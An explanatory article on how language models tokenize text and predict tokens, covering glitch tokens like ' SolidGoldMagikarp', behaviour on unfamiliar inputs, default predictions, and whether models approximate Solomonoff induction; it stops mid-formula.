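# Glitch tokens, repeated words and gibberish as evidence about a language model's prior

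## How a language model reads tokens and predicts the next one

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational model, answered "distribute" when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp". The string is a single entry, number 43,453, in the list of 50,257 text pieces that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models read and write, yet ChatGPT could not copy it. Entries that a model cannot handle normally are now called glitch tokens.

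Some inputs, such as glitch tokens, barely appeared in a language model's training data. The model's prediction after such an input might depend on similar text that did appear, or on a general preference that takes over when there is little relevant data. The same two explanations are possible for its predictions after a word repeated hundreds of times, an empty prompt or a string of gibberish.

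### Cutting text into tokens

A token is one entry in a model's vocabulary, a fixed list. Many tokens are whole words, and others are word fragments or punctuation marks. English text averages close to one token per word because English makes up so much of the training data. Text in other languages takes more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), counts 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

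Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, originally a way of compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not write any others. The method splits each word in a sample of text into characters, with a mark for the end of the word. It then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. The designer has to choose only the number of merges.

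Their toy text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" + "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair "w" + "e" occurs eight times and "l" + "o" seven. Two other pairs also occur nine times, but the program breaks ties by taking the pair it found first, so the first merge produces "es". On the recount, "es" + "t" occurs nine times and becomes "est", and the third merge attaches the end-of-word mark to it. The fourth and fifth merges produce "lo" and "low". After ten merges, the 11 starting symbols have become 21, and "newest" is a single token. The word "lowest", which the toy text does not contain, now splits into "low" and "est". Intermediate tokens such as "es" stay in the vocabulary.

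For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, ran the same procedure on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. Text in any script is made of the same 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that starts with all of them can represent any string. After merging, the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, but made an exception for spaces, which is why many tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", begin with a space.

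The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, learns its merges separately, before the model is trained. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, note that it usually learns them from a smaller body of text, which ideally resembles the model's training data but often does not. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile. When the two bodies of text differ, a string can enter the vocabulary but rarely appear in the model's training data, which is probably what happened to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

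The tokenizer converts the string to the number 43,453, and the network receives only that number, not the spelling. The network can learn how to use the number only from texts in which it occurred.

### Input and output vectors

The network looks up each token's number in a table to get the token's input vector, a list of learned numbers. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. A stack of layers, 12 in the smallest and 48 in the largest, then combines the vectors of all the tokens so far into one final vector, usually written *h*, which the model uses to predict the next token.

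A second table holds an output vector for each token. To score a token as the next one, the network multiplies each number in the token's output vector by the corresponding number in *h* and adds up the products. A high score means a likely continuation. Copying " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token therefore depends on both tables. The input vector has to let the layers identify the token, and the output vector has to give it the top score at the point where the network should repeat it.

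Some models use the same table for both roles, which is called weight tying. Their tables are tied, while models with two separate tables have untied ones. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying after experiments on recurrent networks, the type that came before today's transformers. On one standard test corpus, tying shrank their large model from 66 to 51 million learned numbers and also lowered its prediction error. This saving is much of the reason small models use tying. In the smallest GPT-2, which has tied tables, the shared table holds about 39 million numbers, a third of the model's 117 million, and a separate output table would add another 39 million.

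As models grow, the saving matters less, and developers have moved away from tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have tied tables up to 4 billion parameters (learned numbers) and untied tables from 8 billion. They also list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. The smaller Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models are still tied, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026).

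When a model uses one table for both input and output, the table tends to resemble an output table more than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model, one tied (with a shared table) and one untied (with separate tables). After they aligned the tables with a linear transformation, the tied table's vectors had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output vectors and 0.525 to its input vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The two versions learned from slightly different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, showed the same pattern (0.637 for output and 0.507 for input). Based on their evidence, the cause is that the output side produces much larger corrections early in training. A token therefore enters a tied model as a vector shaped mostly by its role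 as a possible prediction.

### Softmax and cross-entropy loss

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *k* has score $s_k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, " mat", " floor" and " moon", and the text is "The cat sat on the". If *h* is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1, 0) for " mat", (0, 1) for " floor" and (−1, 1) for " moon", the scores are 2, 1 and −1. Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.705 for " mat", 0.260 for " floor" and 0.035 for " moon".

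| Token | Score | Probability | Loss if it comes next | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " mat" | 2 | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| " floor" | 1 | 0.259 | 1.35 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| " moon" | −1 | 0.035 | 3.35 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. The cross-entropy loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If " mat" follows, the loss is 0.35. If " moon" follows, the loss is 3.35, because the model gave it a much lower probability. The training procedure repeatedly averages the loss over many positions and shifts every learned number slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to that average. A model with a perplexity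 of 10 has the same average loss as one that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of which is correct.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a model minimises it by giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency. Suppose that after some phrase the training text has " mat" in 70% of cases and " floor" in 30%. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.76. So when a phrase occurs thousands of times in training, the loss pushes the model towards the observed frequencies. A phrase that never occurs contributes no loss, so the model's prediction after it is a side effect of what it learned from other text.

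### Sampling and temperature

To write text, a language model usually draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that has read "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, once "all" is appended, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product of the two, about 0.34. The probability of a whole document is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

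Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every score by a number *T* before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. The table's last two columns show the cat sentence at *T* = 0.5, where " mat" gets most of the probability, and at *T* = 2, where " moon" rises from under 4% to 12%. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn that sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" means always choosing the top token, and in principle the same prompt then gives the same answer every time.

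Even at temperature 1, sampling can pick an unsuitable token because the vocabulary contains so many of them. If 50,000 such tokens each have a probability of one in a million, together they hold 5%, so about one draw in twenty picks one of them. In an example from the University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models*, plain sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Many systems therefore draw only from the most likely tokens, for instance those that together make up 90% of the probability. An odd word in a model's output may thus come from the random draw even though the model's prediction was sensible. Experiments on strange inputs often use temperature 0 to rule this out.

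### Base models and chat models

The training described so far, predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is called a base model. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A base model continues documents, and it will often answer a question because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely next token is "Charles". But lists of quiz questions without answers are also common, so a base model given only a question may add another question.

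A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. In one stage, instruction tuning, the model learns from hundreds of thousands of instructions and questions paired with suitable replies. Later stages reward replies that people prefer. A chat model's prompt usually contains special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and where the assistant's reply should start.

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow an odd string with a page of unrelated text. A chat model has also learned to respond to a user, so it may apologise, say it did not hear, or answer a question nobody asked. Both pretraining and the later training affect its reply, so an experimenter who wants to study pretraining alone needs the base model. For the most famous systems, including ChatGPT, outsiders could test only the version that had been through both stages of training.

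### Priors and posteriors

People discussing what a model "expects" borrow the terms prior and posterior from probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards.

A box holds 100 coins, of which 99 are fair and one has heads on both sides. You draw a coin without inspecting it, so your prior probability that it is the two-headed one is 1%. You flip it five times and get five heads. A fair coin does this once in 32 tries on average, while the two-headed coin does it every time, so the evidence favours the two-headed coin by 32 to 1. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives posterior odds of 32 to 99, or a probability of about 24%, so the coin is still probably fair. After ten heads, the probability that it is two-headed is 91%.

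If half the coins in the box were fair and half two-headed, the same five heads would leave you 97% sure you had a trick coin. Only the prior has changed. After 20 heads, you would be more than 99.9% sure with either box, so the prior matters most when evidence is scarce. Before the first flip, the prior is all you have. With the first box, you should expect heads with probability 0.505, slightly above one half because of the one two-headed coin.

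The meaning of "prior" for a language model depends on what counts as the evidence. If the evidence is the training text, the prior is what the network would tend to predict before training. If the evidence is a prompt, the prior is what the trained network would tend to predict before it processes any of the prompt.

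## Inputs outside the training data

To see what training settles about a prompt that never came up in it, write the average loss as a sum over contexts, where a context is all the text before the token to be predicted:

$$L = \sum_c P(c)\,\ell(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of training positions where context $c$ occurs, and $\ell(c)$ is the model's average cross-entropy loss at those positions. The support of the training distribution is the set of contexts with $P(c) > 0$.

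A context outside the support has $P(c) = 0$, so its term in the sum is zero whatever the model predicts there. Suppose context A makes up 60% of training positions and context B the other 40%, and a model has a loss of 0.61 after A and 1.20 after B, for an average of 0.85. Context C never occurs, so the average stays at 0.85 whether the model gives " mat" a probability of 99% or 1% after C.

A neural network uses the same weights (its learned numbers) for every context, so training on contexts A and B also changes its prediction after a context C that is not in its training data. If the model instead stored a separate list of probabilities for each context, its prediction after C would stay at its starting value. The network's prediction after C depends on the training data and on its inductive bias, which is what it tends to predict where the data leave the answer open. The inductive bias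 comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

More training data does not always improve a model's predictions on inputs outside that data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider three rules that each answer yes or no to infinitely many inputs. At least two of the rules must agree on every input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all the training examples come from inputs where that pair agrees, no learner can tell which of the two rules is right, even after a trillion examples. This is a worst case, in which an adversary picks the training inputs, but a model trained in the ordinary way can similarly fit every five-digit addition in its training data and then fail on six-digit sums. Any guarantee about new inputs has to specify how they relate to the training inputs.

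### Why nearly every long prompt is new

Taken literally, the definition of support also excludes most ordinary prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens, more than eight times the 15 trillion tokens used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. There are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that in held-out passages of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences never occur in the training part. In text generated by models trained on the collection, these shares were lower, at 2% to 3% and 17% to 22%. Beyond six words, almost every sequence the models generated was new, and the share of new sequences was higher than in the human text. Because people also write new sequences all the time, *Evaluating n-Gram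 Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compares a model's novelty with that of human text from after the training data's cut-off date.

"The training distribution" could mean the finite list of contexts in the training text, which is what the loss averages over, or the whole process by which people produce text. Nearly every prompt of useful length lies outside the support of the first, including prompts that models answer well, but almost nothing lies outside the support of the second, because somebody might type any string. Under either definition, support doesn't separate the prompts that models handle well from those they mishandle.

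Coverage, meaning how densely the training data sample the neighbourhood of an input, is more useful because it comes in degrees. A neighbourhood requires a distance, and a distance requires some way of turning a context into numbers. If $\phi$ is a function that does this, the coverage of a prompt $x$ at radius $r$ is the probability that a training context $c$, drawn at random, lies within $r$ of it:

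$$\text{coverage}_r(x) = P\big(\lVert \phi(c) - \phi(x) \rVert \le r\big)$$

Whether the training data covers a prompt depends heavily on $\phi$. If $\phi$ only records the exact words, every new prompt has zero coverage at a small radius. If $\phi(c)$ is instead the final vector *h* that the network computes from the context, the vector for "A cat was sitting on the" is probably close to those of many training contexts, even if that exact sequence never appears in the training text.

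*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses a cruder measure that needs only the text. For each word, it finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text of OLMo, an open model, and counts how often the word follows that run in the training text. Familiar phrases get high probabilities and new ones get low probabilities. But the method matches exact words, so a single synonym can make a common remark look new.

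Networks often do well on inputs slightly outside the support of their training data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a small image network trained on rotated handwritten digits. The network was tested at every 5 degrees of rotation from −25 to 125, and its accuracy was nearly identical between −5 and 85 degrees, a range that includes angles missing from its training data. It had presumably learned features of digits that change little with a few more degrees of rotation.

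How new a prompt is depends on what the network has learned to represent, so the same prompt can be familiar to one network and strange to another. Even a prompt with high coverage may not get a sensible answer, because the network may mistakenly represent a strange input as similar to familiar ones. ChatGPT's reply of "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp" may be an example.

### Four grades of unfamiliar input

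Training constrains a model's response to some strange inputs more than others. It constrains the response least when the prompt contains a token that never occurred in the training text. Every context containing that token lies outside the support of the training distribution, and the network has had no chance to learn what follows it. The token's input vector is not a reliable guide to which other prompts this one resembles.

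Many more inputs consist of familiar tokens in an order that never appeared in training. Most everyday prompts are of this kind, and so is gibberish made of common word fragments. The network has learned the vector for each of these tokens from many examples. An ordinary new sentence is close to many training examples in the network's representation, while a random string is probably close to very few.

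An input can also be unusual because it extends a familiar pattern to an extreme length. A word repeated three times is common in songs and transcripts, but one repeated five hundred times is rare. The training data has many examples of short runs and progressively fewer of longer ones, with no sharp boundary. Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this problem, in which a learner sees the correct answers for all strings up to a certain length and must then answer for longer ones.

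Unlike most strange inputs, a nearly empty prompt may fall within the training data. A base model trained with a marker at the start of each document has very often had to predict text from that marker alone. The training loss therefore does determine the prediction, which should match how often documents open in each way. The empty prompt carries little information, so an odd continuation may be an accurate sample of how documents start. A chat model is also trained on conversations, where users rarely send blank messages, so the same empty input may be well covered in pretraining but poorly covered in later training.

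A network produces probabilities for any input, even when its training data contained few similar inputs. These probabilities can come from initial weights that training left largely unchanged, from a default prediction, or from a rule the network learned on other inputs.

### Leftovers of the starting weights

If a weight never affects a prediction during training, changing it doesn't change the loss. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the consequences with image networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and testing while the right answer for any given input stays the same. One of their datasets was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, and the network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight on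 a corner pixel doesn't affect any training prediction.

They studied Bayesian neural networks. Instead of settling on one set of weights, a Bayesian network starts with a prior over weights, updates it on the training data, and averages the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. For a corner weight $w$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w) \propto p(w)$$

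because the probability of the data is the same for every value of $w$. After training, the posterior for that weight is still exactly the prior. If a test image then has noise in its corners, the network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

A fully connected Bayesian network correctly classified 43.2% of digits with added Gaussian noise, compared with 70.6% for a conventionally trained network with a single set of weights. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian version was over 5% better on clean images but correctly classified 44% of heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for the conventional version.

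The same problem arises when two pixels always add up to the same value in training. One combination of their weights and the neuron's constant term then has no effect on the loss, so its posterior equals its prior. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise along particular directions in the space of images. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images damaged the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected the conventional network's. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

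Changing the prior so that weights along the nearly constant directions started close to zero raised a convolutional Bayesian network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. The training images and labels were the same both times, so the prior over the weights must have caused a good part of the errors.

Conventional training usually penalises large weights, which pushes unused weights towards zero. Without the penalty, unused weights keep their starting values. These are usually small, so the unpenalised networks were still fairly robust. When Izmailov and colleagues drew the starting weights from wider ranges, up to ±1 instead of ±0.001, accuracy fell on most kinds of corrupted image.

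These were small image networks, and the sampling method needed too much computation for large ones. But the same arithmetic applies to a language model's input table. Looking up a token amounts to multiplying its row by 1 and every other row by 0, so a token that never occurs in training is like a pixel that is always black. What happens to the token's row depends on the details of the training procedure.

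### Default predictions

On an input that carries no usable signal, a network may drift towards one fixed answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared this answer with the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction $f$ that would give the lowest average loss on the training labels $y_i$ if the network could not see its input:

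$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy loss, this constant prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. A classifier with ten equally common classes would give each of them 10%.

They tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, using three loss functions. They measured how far a test set lay from the training data by training a separate classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it could do so perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant solution.

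Kang and colleagues point out that the score is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. A test set containing only one kind of training image would score high even though that kind is familiar to the network.

Kang and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out why predictions drift to the optimal constant. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the biases, which are fixed values that each layer adds whatever the input. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. Networks that also predicted their own margin of error gave larger margins on less familiar inputs, as the constant solution requires. This is evidence against the simpler explanation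 that all outputs shrink towards zero.

The tendency has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered to fool a digit classifier, produced stronger internal signals than normal images and predictions further from the constant. When photographs of faces were blurred, the predictions of a network that estimated age moved towards the constant, but as speckled noise was added, the predicted ages kept rising. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the speckles as it would to wrinkles. An input can be far from the training data and still activate features that the network has learned, and machine-optimised text might also activate learned features in a language model.

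If a model had to make the same next-token prediction in every context, its best prediction would be the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that a language model moves towards these frequencies when it is uncertain. They used a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count the tokens. The more evenly the model spread its probability over many tokens, the closer its prediction was to the token frequencies.

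This correlation could have many causes, so Stolfo and colleagues also intervened on individual neurons in the last layer. They fixed a neuron at its average value and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the scores that varies with token frequency. For some neurons, most of the effect disappeared, so these neurons work mainly by moving the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies. One of them lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens, which corrects the model's apparent tendency to predict them more often than they occur. Similar neurons exist in the smallest GPT-2 and in a larger Pythia.

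More recently, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the same default to the output table. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, there is one vector that produces approximately the token frequencies when the model scores all its output vectors against it. They measured how much of this vector the final vector *h* contains, and called the amount $\lambda$. The probability of a next token $w$ is then roughly

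$$p(w \mid c) \propto f(w)^{\lambda}\, g(w, c)$$

where $f(w)$ is the token's frequency and $g(w, c)$ is the contribution of the rest of *h*. If one token is 100 times as common as another, its frequency gives it a 100-fold advantage at $\lambda = 1$, a tenfold advantage at 0.5 and none at 0.

Liu and colleagues tracked $\lambda$ through 200 Wikipedia passages. It was high at the start and fell quickly as context accumulated. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, $\lambda$ stayed high throughout. When they joined the beginning of one article to the middle of another, it jumped at the join and then fell again. So $\lambda$ depends on how much usable information the context contains, not on length alone. Larger models generally relied less on token frequencies, and in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters $\lambda$ became slightly negative in long passages, which suppressed common tokens.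 One weakness is that the researchers estimated token frequencies for every model from the Pile, though most of the models were trained on other text.

This default is a product of training. In the Pythia models, the vector came to encode token frequencies within a few thousand training steps. Later training can change the default. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compares models whose finetuning differed only in the target answers to questions they knew little about. On unfamiliar test questions, the models' answers shifted towards the mix of answers in those examples. A chat model's stock reply to a strange input may therefore come from later training.

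A model that falls back on the average of its training data would make a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs. So would a model that prefers simple explanations, because a constant is about the simplest possible rule. This default prediction therefore doesn't show whether a model prefers simple explanations.

### Extending a learned rule

A network can also continue a regularity that it learned from well-covered inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows this for plain networks with many weights, trained by gradient descent and built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the training data, such a network's output becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. If it learned the middle of a parabola, it would continue the curve as a straight line, and its error would grow with distance.

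This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, whose networks settled on a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference to architecture and the number of input dimensions. Softmax outputs are bounded, and normalisation layers rescale the signal inside a network so that it can't grow indefinitely. In high dimensions, a distant input may leave little but the bias terms to determine the output. The paper also argues that settling on a constant can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible constant is less likely to raise suspicion than an extreme number.

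Language models can extend rules beyond their training data despite their softmax and normalisation layers. Copying is an easy example to observe. Transformer components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. Over 100 such sequences, the model's loss and uncertainty both fell sharply in the second copy. One neuron counteracted this growing confidence by flattening the probabilities. When the researchers stopped its activity from rising above its earlier average, the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) fell by up to 70%. The neuron limits the loss when a repetition breaks off, as often happens in real text, but the experiment does not show how well it offsets the model's confidence after hundreds of repetitions.

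Many rules may fit the training data equally well, as Yang and colleagues argue, so something else must determine which one the network follows on inputs outside that data. One candidate is a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, which gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions.

An experimenter with enough access can tell the three influences apart. The effects of leftover starting weights should change if someone retrains the same network from a new random start. A default stays much the same across unrelated strange inputs and resembles some average of the training data. When a network extends a rule, its answers vary with the input in a regular way, as the age estimates did when the noise increased. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model like ChatGPT, so they could only compare its answers to different inputs.

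## Simplicity priors and priors learned from human text

When researchers discuss a language model's prior, they may mean its inductive bias, its human-text prior or Solomonoff's universal prior. The inductive bias is present before the network is trained on any data. The human-text prior is the probabilities the network assigns to text after pretraining, before it is given a prompt. Retraining the same network on different text would change its human-text prior but not its inductive bias. Solomonoff's universal prior, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is a mathematical ideal that gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions, and no actual network has it.

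### How training data become a prior

Suppose a network trains on millions of sequences of coin flips, each produced by a coin drawn from the earlier box of 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, with no label showing which coin was used. Five heads again put the probability of the two-headed coin at 24%, so the network minimises its loss by giving heads a probability of 0.62 on the next flip. If half the coins in the box had been two-headed, that probability would be 0.985. Two networks with identical starting weights, each trained on a different one of these boxes, could therefore make different predictions after the same five heads, because each has learned the mix of coins in its box as its prior.

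Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of work at Google DeepMind, state the general result. If a source $\tau$ supplies a share $\psi(\tau)$ of the training sequences, the predictor with the lowest loss is the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,p(x \mid \tau)$$

where $p(x \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the source produces the sequence $x$. To predict the next symbol, this mixture raises the weight of the sources that fit the prompt and lowers the weight of the others. For a language model, the sources are roughly the kinds of document in its training text. A prompt that opens like a recipe makes recipes more probable, and the model continues accordingly.

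Small networks can come very close to this ideal. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, matched the exact Bayesian answer on new sequences of coin flips, and their internal states tracked the counts of heads and tails. In another experiment, LSTMs and transformers learned to predict sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The exact algorithm for this task works at any length. Both kinds of network matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs did somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, probably because of how they encode positions.

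These results hold for predictors that reach the lowest possible loss, on inputs within the support of their training data. Outside the support, $\xi(x)$ is zero, and computing each source's weight means dividing zero by zero. The human-text prior therefore defines no prediction, and the network's inductive bias determines the output. Even on ordinary inputs, large language models are only roughly Bayesian. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift on average as it reads its own samples, but Genewein and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models' forecasts drifted.

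### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's prior is also a mixture, but its sources are all possible computer programs. Take a universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program, and write each program as a string of bits. The prior probability of a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, which is also the chance of producing it by flipping a coin ten times. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

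The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is the share of this weight that belongs to programs which continue with $a$:

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose only two programs matter for the string 0101. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program writes 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If a 1 arrives instead, the shorter program drops out of the sum. As *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) points out, the prior favours simple explanations but includes every explanation, so enough data can still establish a complicated rule.

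This prior is attractive because it comes with a guarantee about its errors, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. If a mixture gives some predictor $\mu$ a weight $w$, then the mixture assigns any string $x$ a probability of at least $w\,\mu(x)$. Its total loss is therefore at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than that of $\mu$. A predictor that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, so the mixture's loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that predictor's, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

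Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because some programs run forever without producing $x$ and no general method can identify them all. Sterkenburg adapts an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable substitute can keep the full guarantee. For any computable predictor of bits, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of the sequence, while a predictor written for that sequence loses none.

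Language models are computable, so none of them can have Solomonoff's full guarantee. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal. A language model can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction only in a weaker sense, such as by making similar predictions on the strings it usually receives.

### The invariance theorem

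The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as a text may be longer in one language than in another. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes machine $U$ output $x$, which is called the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}$$

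*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the proof. $U$ can run a simulator of $V$, so putting this simulator in front of any program for $V$ makes a program for $U$. The constant is the length of the simulator, which does not depend on $x$. By the same argument, switching machines lowers the prior probability of any string by at most a factor of $2^{c_{UV}}$.

A 1,000-bit simulator adds little to a million-bit description, but prompts are much shorter. Ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary take only 156 bits to write out in full, so the simulator's length may matter more than anything in the prompt. Muhlstein shows that, for any finite set of rules that fit the data, a suitable choice of machine can rank them in any order of simplicity.

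### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) present what they argue is a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's rule. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed a similar idea as a hypothesis in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, with evidence for and against it.

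The proof turns a trained model into a family of programs. A compression method called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to encode a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, so a model that predicts $x$ well gives it a short code. Each program $f(x,s)$ contains this code, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed $s$. It decodes $x$ and then lets the model write a continuation, using the seed for the random draws. Adding up the weights of these programs gives

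$$\overline{M}(x) = \sum_s 2^{-\ell(f(x,s))} \le M(x)$$

The inequality holds because every program in the family outputs a string that begins with $x$, so $M(x)$ already includes them all. A lower loss means a shorter code and therefore a larger $\overline{M}(x)$.

Wan and Mei's theorem also states that $\overline{M}(x)$ approaches $M(x)$ as the loss falls, but their argument does not prove this, because a lower bound can rise and still stay far below the quantity it bounds. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) raise this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, arguing that programs unrelated to the language model may hold most of the weight in $M$.

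A program that runs the smallest GPT-2 must include the model's weights, which take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Counting those bits would make the prior probability of every program in the family negligible. Wan and Mei avoid this problem by choosing a universal machine with the trained weights built in. The invariance theorem permits this choice, but its constant could then be as large as the weights themselves. A prior defined on such a machine also depends on the training text, because strings that resemble human writing count as simple.

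Their second theorem concerns prediction. For a context $x$ of $t$ tokens, where $t$ is large,

$$M(a \mid x) \approx \overline{M}(a \mid x) \approx \frac{t^2}{4(t+1)^2}\,P(a \mid x)$$

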